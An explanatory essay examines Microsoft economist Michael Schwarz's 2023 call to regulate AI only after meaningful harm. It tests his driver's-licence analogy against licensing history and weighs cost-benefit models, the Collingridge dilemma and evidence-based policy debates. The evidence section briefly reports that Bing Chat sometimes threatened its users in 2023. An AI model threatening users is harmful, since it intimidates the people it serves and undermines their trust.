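# Michael Schwarz's 2023 remarks on waiting for harm before regulating AI

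## What Schwarz said in Geneva on 3 May 2023

On 3 May 2023, Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, told a World Economic Forum panel in Geneva that people would use artificial intelligence to cause real damage. He also said that governments should regulate the technology, but not until some meaningful harm had happened. News agencies reported the remarks worldwide within hours, and readers encountered them either as a warning about AI or as advice to leave it unregulated for now.

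The remarks belong to a long-running dispute about when to make rules for a new technology. Regulation before harm, which economists call ex ante regulation, includes licences and required tests. Regulation after harm, or ex post regulation, responds to damage that has already occurred. Schwarz argued for regulation after harm for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request.

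### The speaker and the panel

Schwarz came to the question as a specialist in markets. According to Microsoft's biography of him, *Michael Schwarz*, he was on the economics faculty at Harvard and then ran economics research at Yahoo, where he worked out how to set minimum prices in auctions for search advertising. He then spent six years at Google, partly as chief scientist of the navigation app Waze and partly as chief economist of the cloud business. At Microsoft his office forecasts demand, works on prices and discounts for products such as Windows, and designs marketplaces. The biography mentions no work on AI safety. In *Monday Evening Keynote*, a talk at an Atlanta Fed conference, Schwarz (2025) recalled that he had spent his time on pricing and business models until AI "hijacked" his life and he turned to measuring its effect on productivity. This background prepares him well to judge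 the economic costs of a rule, but gives him no particular authority on how AI systems fail or how people abuse them.

The session, "Growth Hotspots: Harnessing the Generative AI Revolution", was part of the World Economic Forum's two-day Growth Summit. The Forum's *Growth Hotspots* (2023) lists the other speakers as Nicole Sahin, founder and chief executive of Globalization Partners; Mihir Shukla, co-founder and chief executive of Automation Anywhere; and Gevorg Mantashyan, first deputy minister of high-tech industry in Armenia. CNN anchor Zain Asher moderated. Judging by their titles, none of the participants worked mainly on the risks of AI.

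Schwarz spoke five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, faster than any earlier technology. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and invested again in 2021, and in January 2023 it extended the partnership with a further $10 billion.

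Fortune (2023) reported that on 29 March a group of AI researchers and industry figures had called in an open letter for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Gans classes the letter as a call for ex ante regulation, so it contrasts with what Schwarz went on to say. Two days before the panel, the *New York Times* published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create the techniques behind current AI and had just left Google. Hinton said it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using AI for bad things. The day after the panel, US Vice President Kamala Harris was due to meet the heads of Microsoft, Alphabet and OpenAI to discuss the risks.

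### The argument, claim by claim

The World Economic Forum posted a fifty-minute recording without a transcript, so the remarks have mostly circulated in the versions reporters wrote down. The fullest is in *‘We shouldn’t regulate AI until we see meaningful harm’* (2023), an article by the technology news site The Sociable. Baschuk's *AI ‘will cause real damage,’ Microsoft chief economist warns*, for Bloomberg, and Prakash's *Microsoft’s chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be ‘used by bad actors’* (2023), for Fortune, include sentences missing from that article. The claims below are in logical order, which may not be the order in which Schwarz made them.

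Schwarz's argument starts with jobs. He said people who worry about AI taking jobs are "paranoid", because it is a good thing when AI makes people more productive. According to the Forum's own write-up, Whiting (2023), in *Growth Summit 2023*, he added that mankind "ought to be better off" when it can produce more with less work and fewer resources. But a society can grow richer overall while particular workers lose their livelihoods, and another of his remarks, "If we play it right, we'll all be better off", implies that the benefit to everyone depends on handling AI well. Hinton thought AI might take away more than drudgery. According to Baschuk's report, Schwarz also told the panel that AI makes no difference at first but "changes everything in the long run", which makes "paranoid" easier to defend for 2023 than for the decades after it.

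In his view, the main worry was "bad actors", his term for people who misuse AI on purpose. He mentioned spammers and people who want to manipulate elections, reasoning that "breaking is much easier than building". He seems not to have elaborated, but comparing accounting with spam illustrates the point. A system has to get nearly everything right, day after day, to replace an accountant, whereas a spammer can send a million messages, have almost all of them ignored and still make money. AI may therefore be able to do damage while it is still far too unreliable to do anyone's job.

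Schwarz acknowledged that AI could do harm. In Morningstar's *AI Could 'Cause Real Damage', says Microsoft's Chief Economist* (2023), a Dow Jones report, he calls the car a "wonderful invention" whose engines still cause thousands of deaths. He hopes that AI will never become as deadly, then says he is "quite confident" that bad actors will use it. The Sociable also quotes him as saying that "we have to be very careful and very vigilant".

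Asked about regulation, Schwarz said that "clearly, we have to regulate it", but without throwing out the baby with the bathwater or starting from "abstract principles". He said regulators should wait for "some meaningful harm that is actually happening — not imaginary scenarios". Asher asked, "You mean, wait until we see harm before we regulate it?" Schwarz said yes, because "we could not predict where or whether your problems would be". The wording is muddled, but he evidently meant that nobody can write a good rule against a problem that nobody has located. He cited driver's licences as a precedent, saying that they were introduced only after dozens of people had died in car accidents, and that this was right. There had to be "at least a little bit of harm", he said, "so that we see what is the real problem".

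Schwarz specifically opposed direct regulation of training sets, the collections of text and images from which a model learns. By Baschuk's account, he said it would be "pretty disastrous" and that "If Congress were to make those decisions about training sets, good luck to us." His objection concerns the competence of legislators, so it would apply even if harm had already occurred.

Schwarz's remarks set two conditions for an AI rule. Harm must already be visible, and the rule must pass a cost-benefit test, so the harm it prevents must be worth more than the benefits it blocks. Schwarz presented these almost as one idea about efficiency, but they are separable. Few economists would dispute the cost-benefit test, and it does not require waiting for harm. A regulator could estimate how likely and how large a future harm is, weigh that against the benefits a rule would block, and act today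 if the rule passed the test. Signatories of the pause letter could accept the test on those terms. Only the demand for visible harm rules out acting on a forecast, so that is the part of his position that needs defending.

Schwarz was also vaguer about how much harm he meant. He spoke of "meaningful harm", "real harm" and "at least a little bit of harm", which are different thresholds. One pensioner cheated by a cloned voice is a little bit of harm, but it is unclear whether that is meaningful enough for lawmakers to act. The only figure he gave, a thousand dollars of damage to somebody, suggests a low threshold.

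### Expecting harm and advising delay

Asher's surprise is understandable, since Schwarz was confident that harm was coming and still wanted to wait. But to design a rule, a legislator needs to know what kind of harm to expect, how it will happen and who will cause it. A city council can be certain of traffic accidents next year and still not know which junction needs a light. Gans argues formally that if regulators learn about harms only by watching people use a technology, faster adoption can be the better policy even for a moderately pessimistic regulator. The case is strongest when society can reverse the adoption later.

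Schwarz's position is therefore consistent, but it commits him to accepting that some people will be hurt first and that everyone else will benefit from what is learned from their losses. He was fairly open about this, having just said that it was right for licensing to come after deaths.

The position also assumes that someone will notice the harm and trace it to AI. This may be easy with fraud, because victims complain, but a forged recording that shifts a few thousand votes might never be discovered. The position further assumes that a late rule can still contain the damage. Waiting works poorly against irreversible harm, meaning damage that continues or that nobody can repair even after a rule passes. Elections, which Schwarz himself used as an example, are a difficult case because a country can seldom rerun one.

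His answer to Asher has the same weakness. He said nobody could predict where the problems would be, yet he had predicted two of them himself. In his defense, predicting a harm is far from knowing how to prevent it. Manipulation might come through forged audio or mass-produced text, and a rule against one would do little about the other. That defense seems fair, but it narrows his claim to the point that nobody yet knows how to stop certain foreseeable harms, which is as good a reason to study them early as to wait.

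Schwarz's remark that "breaking is much easier than building" also supports arguments both for and against waiting. If misuse is quick and the economic gains are slow, society bears the most harm for the least benefit during the waiting period. But the harm that Schwarz wanted to see before regulating would then appear early, and the wait would be short. Since he had said that AI clearly needs regulation, he would then be obliged to support any rule that passed his cost-benefit test.

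### How the press reported it

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023) is timestamped 8:46 UTC, about an hour after the session was scheduled to end. It opens with the danger of AI in unscrupulous hands and reaches the advice to wait in its third paragraph, mostly in paraphrase. The *Spokesman-Review* in Washington State, the Taipei Times (2023) and The Star (2023) in Malaysia reprinted the story, with the *Spokesman-Review* and The Star using the same headline. The Sociable put the advice to wait in its headline and the warning second. Bloomberg's report thus presented Schwarz as a worried insider, while The Sociable's presented him as an executive telling governments not to interfere. Both reports are accurate in what they cover, but The Sociable's includes the exchange with Asher, which contains the reasoning behind the advice.

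Other accounts softened or omitted Schwarz's view that lawmakers should wait. Prakash moves straight from the warning to the cost-benefit question and never plainly states that view, so Schwarz seems to ask for little more than balanced rules. In the Dow Jones report, he advises lawmakers to "tread carefully". Whiting quotes the optimism about productivity and mentions regulation and bad actors only as topics the panellists discussed.

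The wording also varies. Bloomberg quotes Schwarz as saying that AI can do damage "in the hands of spammers with elections and so on". Fortune has "spammers, people who want to manipulate elections and so on", and The Sociable's longer quotation includes the same two groups. Bloomberg's version is probably a transcription error, since the other two agree and make sense. Bloomberg also ends the cost-benefit question at "less important", while The Sociable's quotation goes on to the harm that the rule would prevent.

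Later rewrites departed further from Schwarz's words. The Washington Examiner's *AI will cause ‘real damage’ in hands of bad actors* tidied the grammar of the elections quotation and reported that Schwarz had warned of misinformation, which narrows what he said. Fox Business' *Microsoft executive warns AI will cause 'real damage' in the wrong hands* made a more serious change by paraphrasing him as saying that lawmakers should wait for "a clear threat". A threat comes before the harm, so this version would let legislators act on a convincing forecast, which Schwarz had argued against.

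Microsoft neither endorsed nor rejected the advice. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company expected advances in AI to "solve many more challenges than they present", and that those who create world-changing technologies "must also ensure that the technology is used responsibly". The statement addresses companies' responsibilities to the public but not what governments should do. It fits with Schwarz's remarks, since he asked only legislators to wait and said, in Baschuk's report, that Microsoft was working on guardrails for its AI tools.

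The remarks seem to have drawn little considered criticism at the time. In *'We Shouldn't Regulate AI Until We See Meaningful Harm'*, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason linked to The Sociable's article and added a single sentence calling the industry's talk about AI "more unhinged by the day". Slashdot's *AI 'Will Cause Real Damage,' Microsoft Chief Economist Warns* (2023), a technology forum thread that quoted Bloomberg's text, drew over a hundred comments, many of them about unemployment, inequality or, for a long stretch, gun control. One commenter wanted prison terms for anyone who made an unlabelled deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or voice recording made with AI). Another suspected that Microsoft would help to shape the rules and then use them against its competitors.

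## The driver's-licence comparison and the history of licensing

Schwarz based his advice on one historical example, the driver's licence. As The Sociable quoted him, "many dozens of people died in car accidents" before licences were introduced, and requiring them for the first two cars on the road would have been "a big mistake". He said, "We would have completely screwed up that regulation." Prakash also reports that Schwarz hoped AI would never become as deadly as the internal combustion engine, which is a looser comparison.

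The example combines two claims, that dozens of people died before any government required drivers to have a licence and that those deaths taught governments how to write the rule. The first could be true without the second, because a government can easily wait for the deaths and learn nothing from them.

### How many had died when licences came in

The earliest document described as a driving licence belonged to the German car inventor Carl Benz. According to the German patent office, DPMA, a district office in Baden issued it on 1 August 1888. MercedesBlog's *Mercedes-Benz Museum* quotes it as permission to "run test drives with the patent car he produced", so it covered only Benz and his own car. It therefore hardly counts as a counterexample, although cars were then nearly as rare as in Schwarz's hypothetical.

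Paris is a counterexample. A police ordinance that took effect there on 14 August 1893 required number plates, set speed limits and introduced a licence and a driving test, according to MoneyWeek's *14 August 1893*. Candidates had to pull away, steer and stop, and to have a vague idea of why the car had broken down. ONISR's *Les grandes dates de la sécurité routière* (2019), a chronology from France's road-safety observatory, gives the same date for the certificate but attributes the rule to a ministerial circular.

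Nobody seems to have counted French car deaths in those years. ONISR's *Road Crash early data* dates the first accident inquiry to the end of 1903 and the first annual toll, 2,246 deaths, to 1924. But Guinness World Records' *First person killed by a car* names Bridget Driscoll, who walked into the path of a car doing 4 mph in the grounds of Crystal Palace in London on 17 August 1896, three years after the Paris rule. The only earlier victim it mentions is Mary Ward, who fell from a steam carriage in 1869. One or two French deaths might have escaped notice, but dozens are hard to believe, since even in 1899 France had only about 2,500 cars and 8,000 lighter "motocycles", according to Orselli (2009), *Il y a cent ans, la naissance du Code de la route*.

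France extended the requirement to the whole country on 10 March 1899. Cars had killed people there by then. Motor Sport's *On the trail of tragedy* describes a road race near Périgueux on 1 May 1898 in which two competitors died. But the commission that drafted the national decree had started work in January 1897, using the Paris rule as its basis, so those deaths cannot have prompted it.

Chicago passed its ordinance on 6 July 1899. The Henry Ford's *Certificate for Driving an Automobile in Chicago, Illinois, 1900* reproduces certificate number 348, which states that a board had examined H. Gurlitt on his physical ability, "mental qualifications" and mechanical knowledge. Two months after the ordinance, a taxi in Manhattan hit Henry Hale Bliss, who died the next day. Smithsonian Magazine's *On this day in 1899 a car fatally struck a pedestrian* calls him the first American known to have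 died that way.

Schwarz's claim fits the first state laws, which Massachusetts and Missouri passed in 1903. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 36 US deaths in 1900, 54 in 1901, 79 in 1902 and 117 in 1903. Adding the 26 usually given for 1899 brings the total to 195 by the end of 1902 and 312 by the end of 1903. These figures are probably estimates, since 26 deaths in 1899 seems too many when the first known victim died that September. Still, "many dozens" is about right, and Schwarz had the order of events right if by "we" he meant American states, though his claim is wrong about the first licences anywhere.

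### What the early licences tested

The licences introduced after the deaths were mostly weaker than those introduced before them. Massachusetts and Missouri did not require drivers to pass a test (Nix, *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?*, 2016). Neither did Britain, where licences became compulsory on 1 January 1904. A British licence cost five shillings a year, and the country's main automobile club supported it as a means of identification (Veteran Car Run, *An Interesting Read*, 2019).

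A licence issued without a driving test still lets the police identify drivers, and the authorities can withdraw it. In 1913 the Paris police withdrew a motorist's certificate, and he challenged the 1899 decree. In *Labonne* (1919), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld both the certificate requirement and the withdrawal, citing the dangers of motoring. But a licence issued without a test does nothing to keep incompetent beginners off the road, which was the danger Paris and Chicago had addressed from the start.

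The gap between requiring a licence and requiring a test could be very long. The American dates below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), and the British ones from Fone's *Curious Questions*, a history of the driving test.

| Place | Licence required | Test required | National road deaths when the test began |
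|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1893 | 1893 | None recorded |
| Chicago | 1899 | 1899 | 26 |
| Rhode Island | 1908 | 1908 | 751 |
| Massachusetts | 1903 | 1920 | 12,155 |
| Britain | 1904 | 1935 | Over 7,000 (in 1933) |
| Missouri | 1903 | 1952 | 36,088 |
| South Dakota | 1954 | 1959 | 36,223 |

South Dakota was the last state to require a test. In 1930, by the federal dates, only 13 of the 48 states had one. (Nix counts 15, apparently including Hawaii and the District of Columbia.)

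If inexperience of harm had been what held legislators back, Missouri should have been among the first to test its drivers, but it was among the last. Britain's delay is even harder to explain by ignorance. According to Allianz's *100 years of car insurance* (2018), the driver of the car that killed Driscoll had been driving for three weeks, and nobody had told him which side of the road to use. An Englishman, Evelyn Ellis, had already passed the Paris test in 1895. From April 1905 the automobile club offered motorists a voluntary certificate, for which they had to drive in heavy traffic and answer questions on road signs and the law. So by 1905 Britain had the harm, a plausible cause and a working test, but it took another thirty years to make the test compulsory. The delay gave opponents of regulation time to become numerous and organised. When pedestrians' campaigners pressed for stricter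 rules after 1929, Fone writes, motoring associations fought them furiously as an infringement of drivers' liberties.

It is much less clear how many people died because of the delay, and the death totals alone are not enough to work it out. US deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles fell from 379 in 1908 to 117 in 1930, while most states still had no driving test. Better roads, better cars and more practised drivers presumably account for much of that fall. A test also can't establish whether someone who handles a car well that day will later drive drunk. But even if universal testing had prevented only one in a hundred of the 31,204 American road deaths in 1930, it would have saved about 312 people, as many as died in total from 1899 to 1903.

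There is better evidence that the British test screened people out. In its first year, 246,000 people took it and 63% passed, which implies that about 91,000 failed. Before 1935, those applicants would have needed only to pay five shillings for a licence.

### What supports Schwarz

Some of the early French rules aged badly. The Paris ordinance limited cars to 20 km/h in the country and 12 km/h in built-up areas. The 1899 decree raised the limits to 30 and 20, and Orselli writes that within ten years the authorities had given up checking speeds on country roads. In 1912 a commission drafting a new highway code proposed replacing general speed limits for cars with only a requirement that drivers stay in control of their speed. Limits chosen for a few slow cars did not suit the cars that followed, much as Schwarz would have predicted.

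The history of the steering wheel supports Schwarz's argument even better. Early French cars had the driver on the right, where coachmen had sat to keep the whip hand free, although traffic mostly kept to the right and a driver on that side could not see past the vehicle ahead. By 1910 Paris had taxis of both kinds. Émile Massard, who reported to the city council, gave an accident rate of 1.5% for taxis steered from the left and 6 to 7% for those steered from the right. The gap is large, though Massard was campaigning for the left-hand seat and the two groups of taxis may have differed in other ways. No official could have known this in 1893, because it took many accidents to produce the figures.

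Rule-makers then largely ignored them. Manufacturers refused to move the driver's seat because customers thought the right-hand side more dignified. The highway code commission therefore proposed, by a majority of one, to make all of France drive on the left. Local councils overwhelmingly rejected the idea. People can learn things from harm that they failed to foresee, but somebody still has to act on the evidence.

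Britain's "red flag" law is the best historical case for not regulating too early. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead of a road locomotive with a red flag, to warn people riding or driving horses and to signal the driver to stop when necessary. Now I Know's *Not So Fast* quotes the provision and dates its removal to 1896. Parliament wrote it for steam engines, twenty-one years before Benz patented his car, but it later applied to cars too. The rule would easily fail Schwarz's cost-benefit test, because it kept cars behind a pedestrian and so blocked nearly all their benefit.

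How much damage the British law did is less certain, because there were hardly any cars to hold back for most of the time it was in force. France also regulated steam locomotives on its roads, in 1865 and 1866. It later licensed drivers before almost any other country, and by 1900, according to ONISR, it was the world's leading car manufacturer. French motoring might have grown faster without the licence, but it is hard to see the "big mistake" in that record. The two countries differed less in when they regulated than in what they required. A French motorist had to pass a short test, while a British one needed a pedestrian escort.

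Paris could write a tolerable rule so early because its police had over a century of experience with vehicles in crowded streets, which they applied to a new kind of vehicle. Coachmen of public carriages already carried a document called a *permis de conduire*, the name that the French driving licence later took. Transportation History's *1893* traces the number plate to a royal order of 1783 that Paris coachmen fix plates with their names and addresses to their carriages. This history weakens Schwarz's lesson, since regulators can sometimes learn from the harm an older technology caused instead of waiting for harm from the new one. It also limits what his critics can take from Paris, because the method works only when the two technologies are closely alike, which they were not in the case of the red flag law.

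Another point in Schwarz's favour is that anyone weighing a rule against a new technology should also count the harm done by whatever the technology replaces. The *Manchester Courier* counted 513 deaths in British accidents involving horses in the eighteen months to July 1904. The automobile club complained that these deaths caused no outrage, while every motor accident was taken as proof that cars were dangerous.

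### Where cars and AI differ

Cars spread slowly enough for legislators to watch. The United States had 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900, passed one million in 1913 and did not reach 100 million until 1968. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A chatbot account is far easier to acquire than a car, so the comparison overstates the speed of AI, but it does indicate how little time there may be between the first visible harm and very wide use. An American legislature that waited a year after 1900 would have seen annual car deaths rise from 36 to 54. By 2024 the annual toll was 39,254, even though the rate per mile driven had fallen by about 97%, so the first few dozen deaths gave almost no indication of the eventual scale. The size of that toll also makes the combustion engine a very high upper limit for how deadly AI might become.

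Car accidents are also easy to see and locate. Bliss died after an accident at Seventy-fourth Street and Central Park West, and American Heritage's *1899 One Hundred Years Ago* identifies the taxi as Automobile No. 43. A person cheated over the telephone by a synthetic voice may not know that it was synthetic, let alone which model produced it or which country the caller was in. Even visible harm has to be counted, and France had road deaths for a quarter of a century before it had the annual toll of 1924.

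The comparison fits worst for bad actors, who were Schwarz's main worry. Early motorists mostly killed people by accident, and a driving test guards against incompetence, but a criminal can pass one. The number plate is a closer precedent for deliberate misuse. In 1749 a Paris police officer proposed to Louis XV that carriages be registered, mainly to keep better track of criminals. The 1893 ordinance required every car to carry its owner's name and address, so Paris required a means of tracing cars before there were any known accidents. Tracing AI harm to its source may also require some regulation before harm occurs.

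## The cost-benefit test and when it favours waiting

Schwarz used the driver's licence to illustrate a claim about efficiency, which he expressed in dollars. "Did anybody suffer at least a thousand dollars because of that?" he asked, in the remarks quoted by The Sociable. If nobody had, he saw no reason to rush to regulate on "a planet of eight billion people". He added that a government should not prevent a thousand dollars' worth of harm with a rule that also prevents a million dollars' worth of benefit.

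Under Schwarz's thousand-dollar threshold, regulators need not weigh a rule's costs and benefits until harm reaches that amount. He then illustrates the weighing by comparing a thousand dollars of harm prevented with a million dollars of benefit lost. Nobody would defend a rule that costs a thousand times what it saves, so the example is little help with rules whose costs and benefits are close.

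### The test as a formula

An economist would normally extend the test to harm that has not happened yet:

Regulate if p × e × H > B

Here p is the chance that the harm occurs without the rule, H is the size of the harm, e is the share of it the rule would prevent, and B is the value of the benefits the rule would block. Schwarz's version covers the case where the harm has already appeared, so p is 1.

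Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so a rule certain to prevent the loss passes the test if it costs less than $10 million, even when no harm has occurred yet. People reason in much the same way when they insure a house that has never burned down.

When Schwarz told Asher that nobody could predict where the problems would be, he was in effect making a claim about e. If legislators guess wrongly about how the harm will arise, their rule may prevent only a tenth of it. The $1 billion risk then justifies a rule costing up to $1 million instead of $10 million. That is a good reason to expect less from early rules, but it does not make them worthless. Waiting is better only if the early harm is small and regulators learn something from it that they could not have learned otherwise.

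### A two-period example

Take a technology that people will use for two periods. A rule against it would stop all the harm but would cost $1 million per period in lost benefits. There is a 10% chance that the technology does $15 million of harm per period, and only use reveals whether it does. Ignoring interest, the expected costs are:

| Policy | If a later rule can stop the harm | If the harm, once begun, lasts both periods |
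|---|---|---|
| Regulate from the start | $2 million | $2 million |
| Wait, and regulate only if harm appears | 0.1 × (15 + 1) = $1.6 million | 0.1 × 30 = $3 million |
| Never regulate | 0.1 × 30 = $3 million | 0.1 × 30 = $3 million |

Waiting is the better choice if a later rule can stop the harm. In the first period, waiting loses $500,000 on average, because the expected harm of $1.5 million exceeds the rule's cost of $1 million. A comparison limited to that period would therefore favour regulating immediately. In the second period, waiting saves $900,000 on average, because there is a 90% chance that the technology has turned out to be harmless and nobody needs the rule.

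If the harm is irreversible, regulators learn just as much by waiting but cannot use the knowledge, so acting first is better. When it is uncertain whether the harm is irreversible, the early rule becomes the better choice once the chance of irreversibility passes about 29%. The precautionary principle in law is a similar idea. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, state it as a duty not to postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay may have irreversible consequences. They argue that international law already obliges states to apply it to the risk of human extinction from AI.

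The example also assumes that legislators notice the harm and act on it by the second period. If there is only a 50% chance that they will, waiting costs $2.3 million even when the harm is reversible. Waiting is cheaper only if that chance is above about 71%, which seems optimistic given Britain's thirty-year delay over the driving test. If the probability of harm is above 12.5%, the early rule is cheaper even when the harm is reversible and legislators act in time.

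### Two models of how regulators learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) made one of the first formal cases for adopting AI slowly. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", in which it turns out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, across many sectors. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

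In this model a sector should switch when:

gain in output today > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × value of all later losses

As years pass without a disaster, the chance of one falls and the right-hand side shrinks. Sectors where the technology could do the least damage switch early, and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster. The caution depends entirely on some sectors being unable to switch back. If every sector could, the right-hand side would be zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

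In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Better technology should be adopted more slowly partly because they assume that damage grows with capability, and partly because a short delay sacrifices little when the eventual benefits are so large. The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, since they got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

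Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too fast, because firms bear only part of the damage. Disinformation, for example, could ruin a democracy and still make money for a social media platform. They suggest regulating before harm occurs, through taxes on use or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Gans reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how regulators learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, regulators learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". He assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use, and that wider use makes this more likely. Full adoption then yields the expected net benefit today and the option to carry on tomorrow if no harm has appeared.

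In the two-period example, today's benefit is $1 million and today's expected damage is $1.5 million. The option to carry on is worth $900,000, since there is a 90% chance of another $1 million in benefits. The net gain is $400,000, the same amount by which waiting beat the early rule. In Gans's terms, this regulator is a pessimist because expected damage exceeds the benefit, but the regulator should still allow full adoption to learn.

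This result sometimes holds even when adoption is irreversible. Suppose the chance of harm is 7% and any adoption is permanent. If the regulator could learn nothing from the technology's use, it should keep the technology out, because the expected damage of $1.05 million per period exceeds the benefit. In Gans's set-up, however, the regulator should let a little under half the economy adopt the technology in the first period and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. If the chance of harm is 10%, even this partial release is too risky. So when adoption is irreversible, learning by use can justify a staged release, but it makes an optimistic regulator more cautious than one who expects to learn nothing.

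Gans's model is closer to Schwarz's position, since Schwarz also expected regulators to learn from actual harm. Whether the model's central assumption holds depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works for drugs and building materials, but doubts that it can show how people will respond to a technology over time. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions use it. But testers can find out whether a model will write a persuasive fraudulent email before anyone is defrauded.

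Imperfect testing can be worth a delay. In the two-period example with reversible harm, suppose regulators hold back the technology for one period while they test it, then release it if the tests find nothing. With perfect tests, this costs $1.1 million, compared with $1.6 million for waiting for harm before regulating. Testing remains cheaper as long as the tests would catch the harm at least 64% of the time.

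Even Gans (2024), in the magazine article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued for more small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited, rather than simply releasing a technology and watching. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar approach with two stages. A regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or must go through a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers differ in how risky they think their products are, and a regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

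### The Collingridge dilemma

In the models, the cost of a rule is known, but that cost can rise while regulators wait. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". Schwarz's advice addresses the early ignorance but not the later expense. Waiting should raise e in the formula, because regulators learn which rules work, but it can also raise B, because people come to depend on the technology.

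How much B rises varies widely. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives examples of both small and large rises. Governments found out that leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon were harmful and moved industry to more expensive substitutes. In nuclear power, by contrast, heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer, but the US chose light-water reactors for its submarines. Private companies then developed that design for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind.

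A company can quickly change a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, a 2026 paper, makes a related point about late control, arguing that strict rules imposed now would mostly shut down good uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating malicious ones. This counts against strict regulation today, but it also counts against having waited.

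Waiting can also lower e. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone has complete information and may do little once the disease has spread. They argue that where harm can cascade from one system to another, the case for robust intervention may weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. The comparison fits a flaw in widely used trading software better than it fits spam, which filters can still reduce after years of abuse.

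Collingridge thought his dilemma could be resolved, and Eguiluz and colleagues write that he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two solutions, which are keeping the rules flexible enough to change quickly and trying to predict early on how people will live with the technology. Regulators also start with some knowledge relevant to AI. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing authorities already oversee, unlike space travel, which opened up unknown territory. For example, bank regulators knew a good deal about fraud before criminals could use cloned voices to commit it.

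### The dispute over evidence

Schwarz's objection to "imaginary scenarios" has since become part of a wider call for evidence-based AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy needs evidence but argues that setting the threshold too high leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Some effects are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful missions contributed to the neglect of safety warnings before its tenth, when it exploded. Companies also hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, three months before Schwarz's panel, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

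They also warn that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

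These cases are evidence that even after harm becomes visible, an industry can dispute whether it is real or whether its product caused it. They do not directly refute Schwarz, because smoking was already killing people in 1965, so by his own standard it was time to weigh a rule. But a policy of waiting for harm requires someone to decide when the wait is over, and the companies that would bear the cost of a rule have a strong incentive to contest that decision.

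Casper and colleagues solve this by separating rules that limit what developers can do with their systems from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a nutrition label requirement is the second. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it doesn't justify postponing rules that produce information. They list fifteen goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting.

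The two-period example supports them. If legislators have an even chance of noticing reversible harm in time, their best policy is the early rule, which costs $2 million. If compulsory incident reports raise that chance to 90%, waiting costs $1.74 million, so a reporting requirement that costs less than $260,000 in total passes a cost-benefit test before any harm has occurred. It also makes Schwarz's own policy of waiting work better.

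People who want policy based on demonstrated harm have a serious objection, which is that p, the probability of harm, may be impossible to estimate reliably. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If the chance of a $1 billion loss could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, the expected loss could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million, and the formula could be used to justify almost any rule. But a regulator who waits because p is unknown is still acting as though it were small. The objection is most convincing against expensive rules for unprecedented disasters, and much less convincing against rules on fraud, where there are decades of data.

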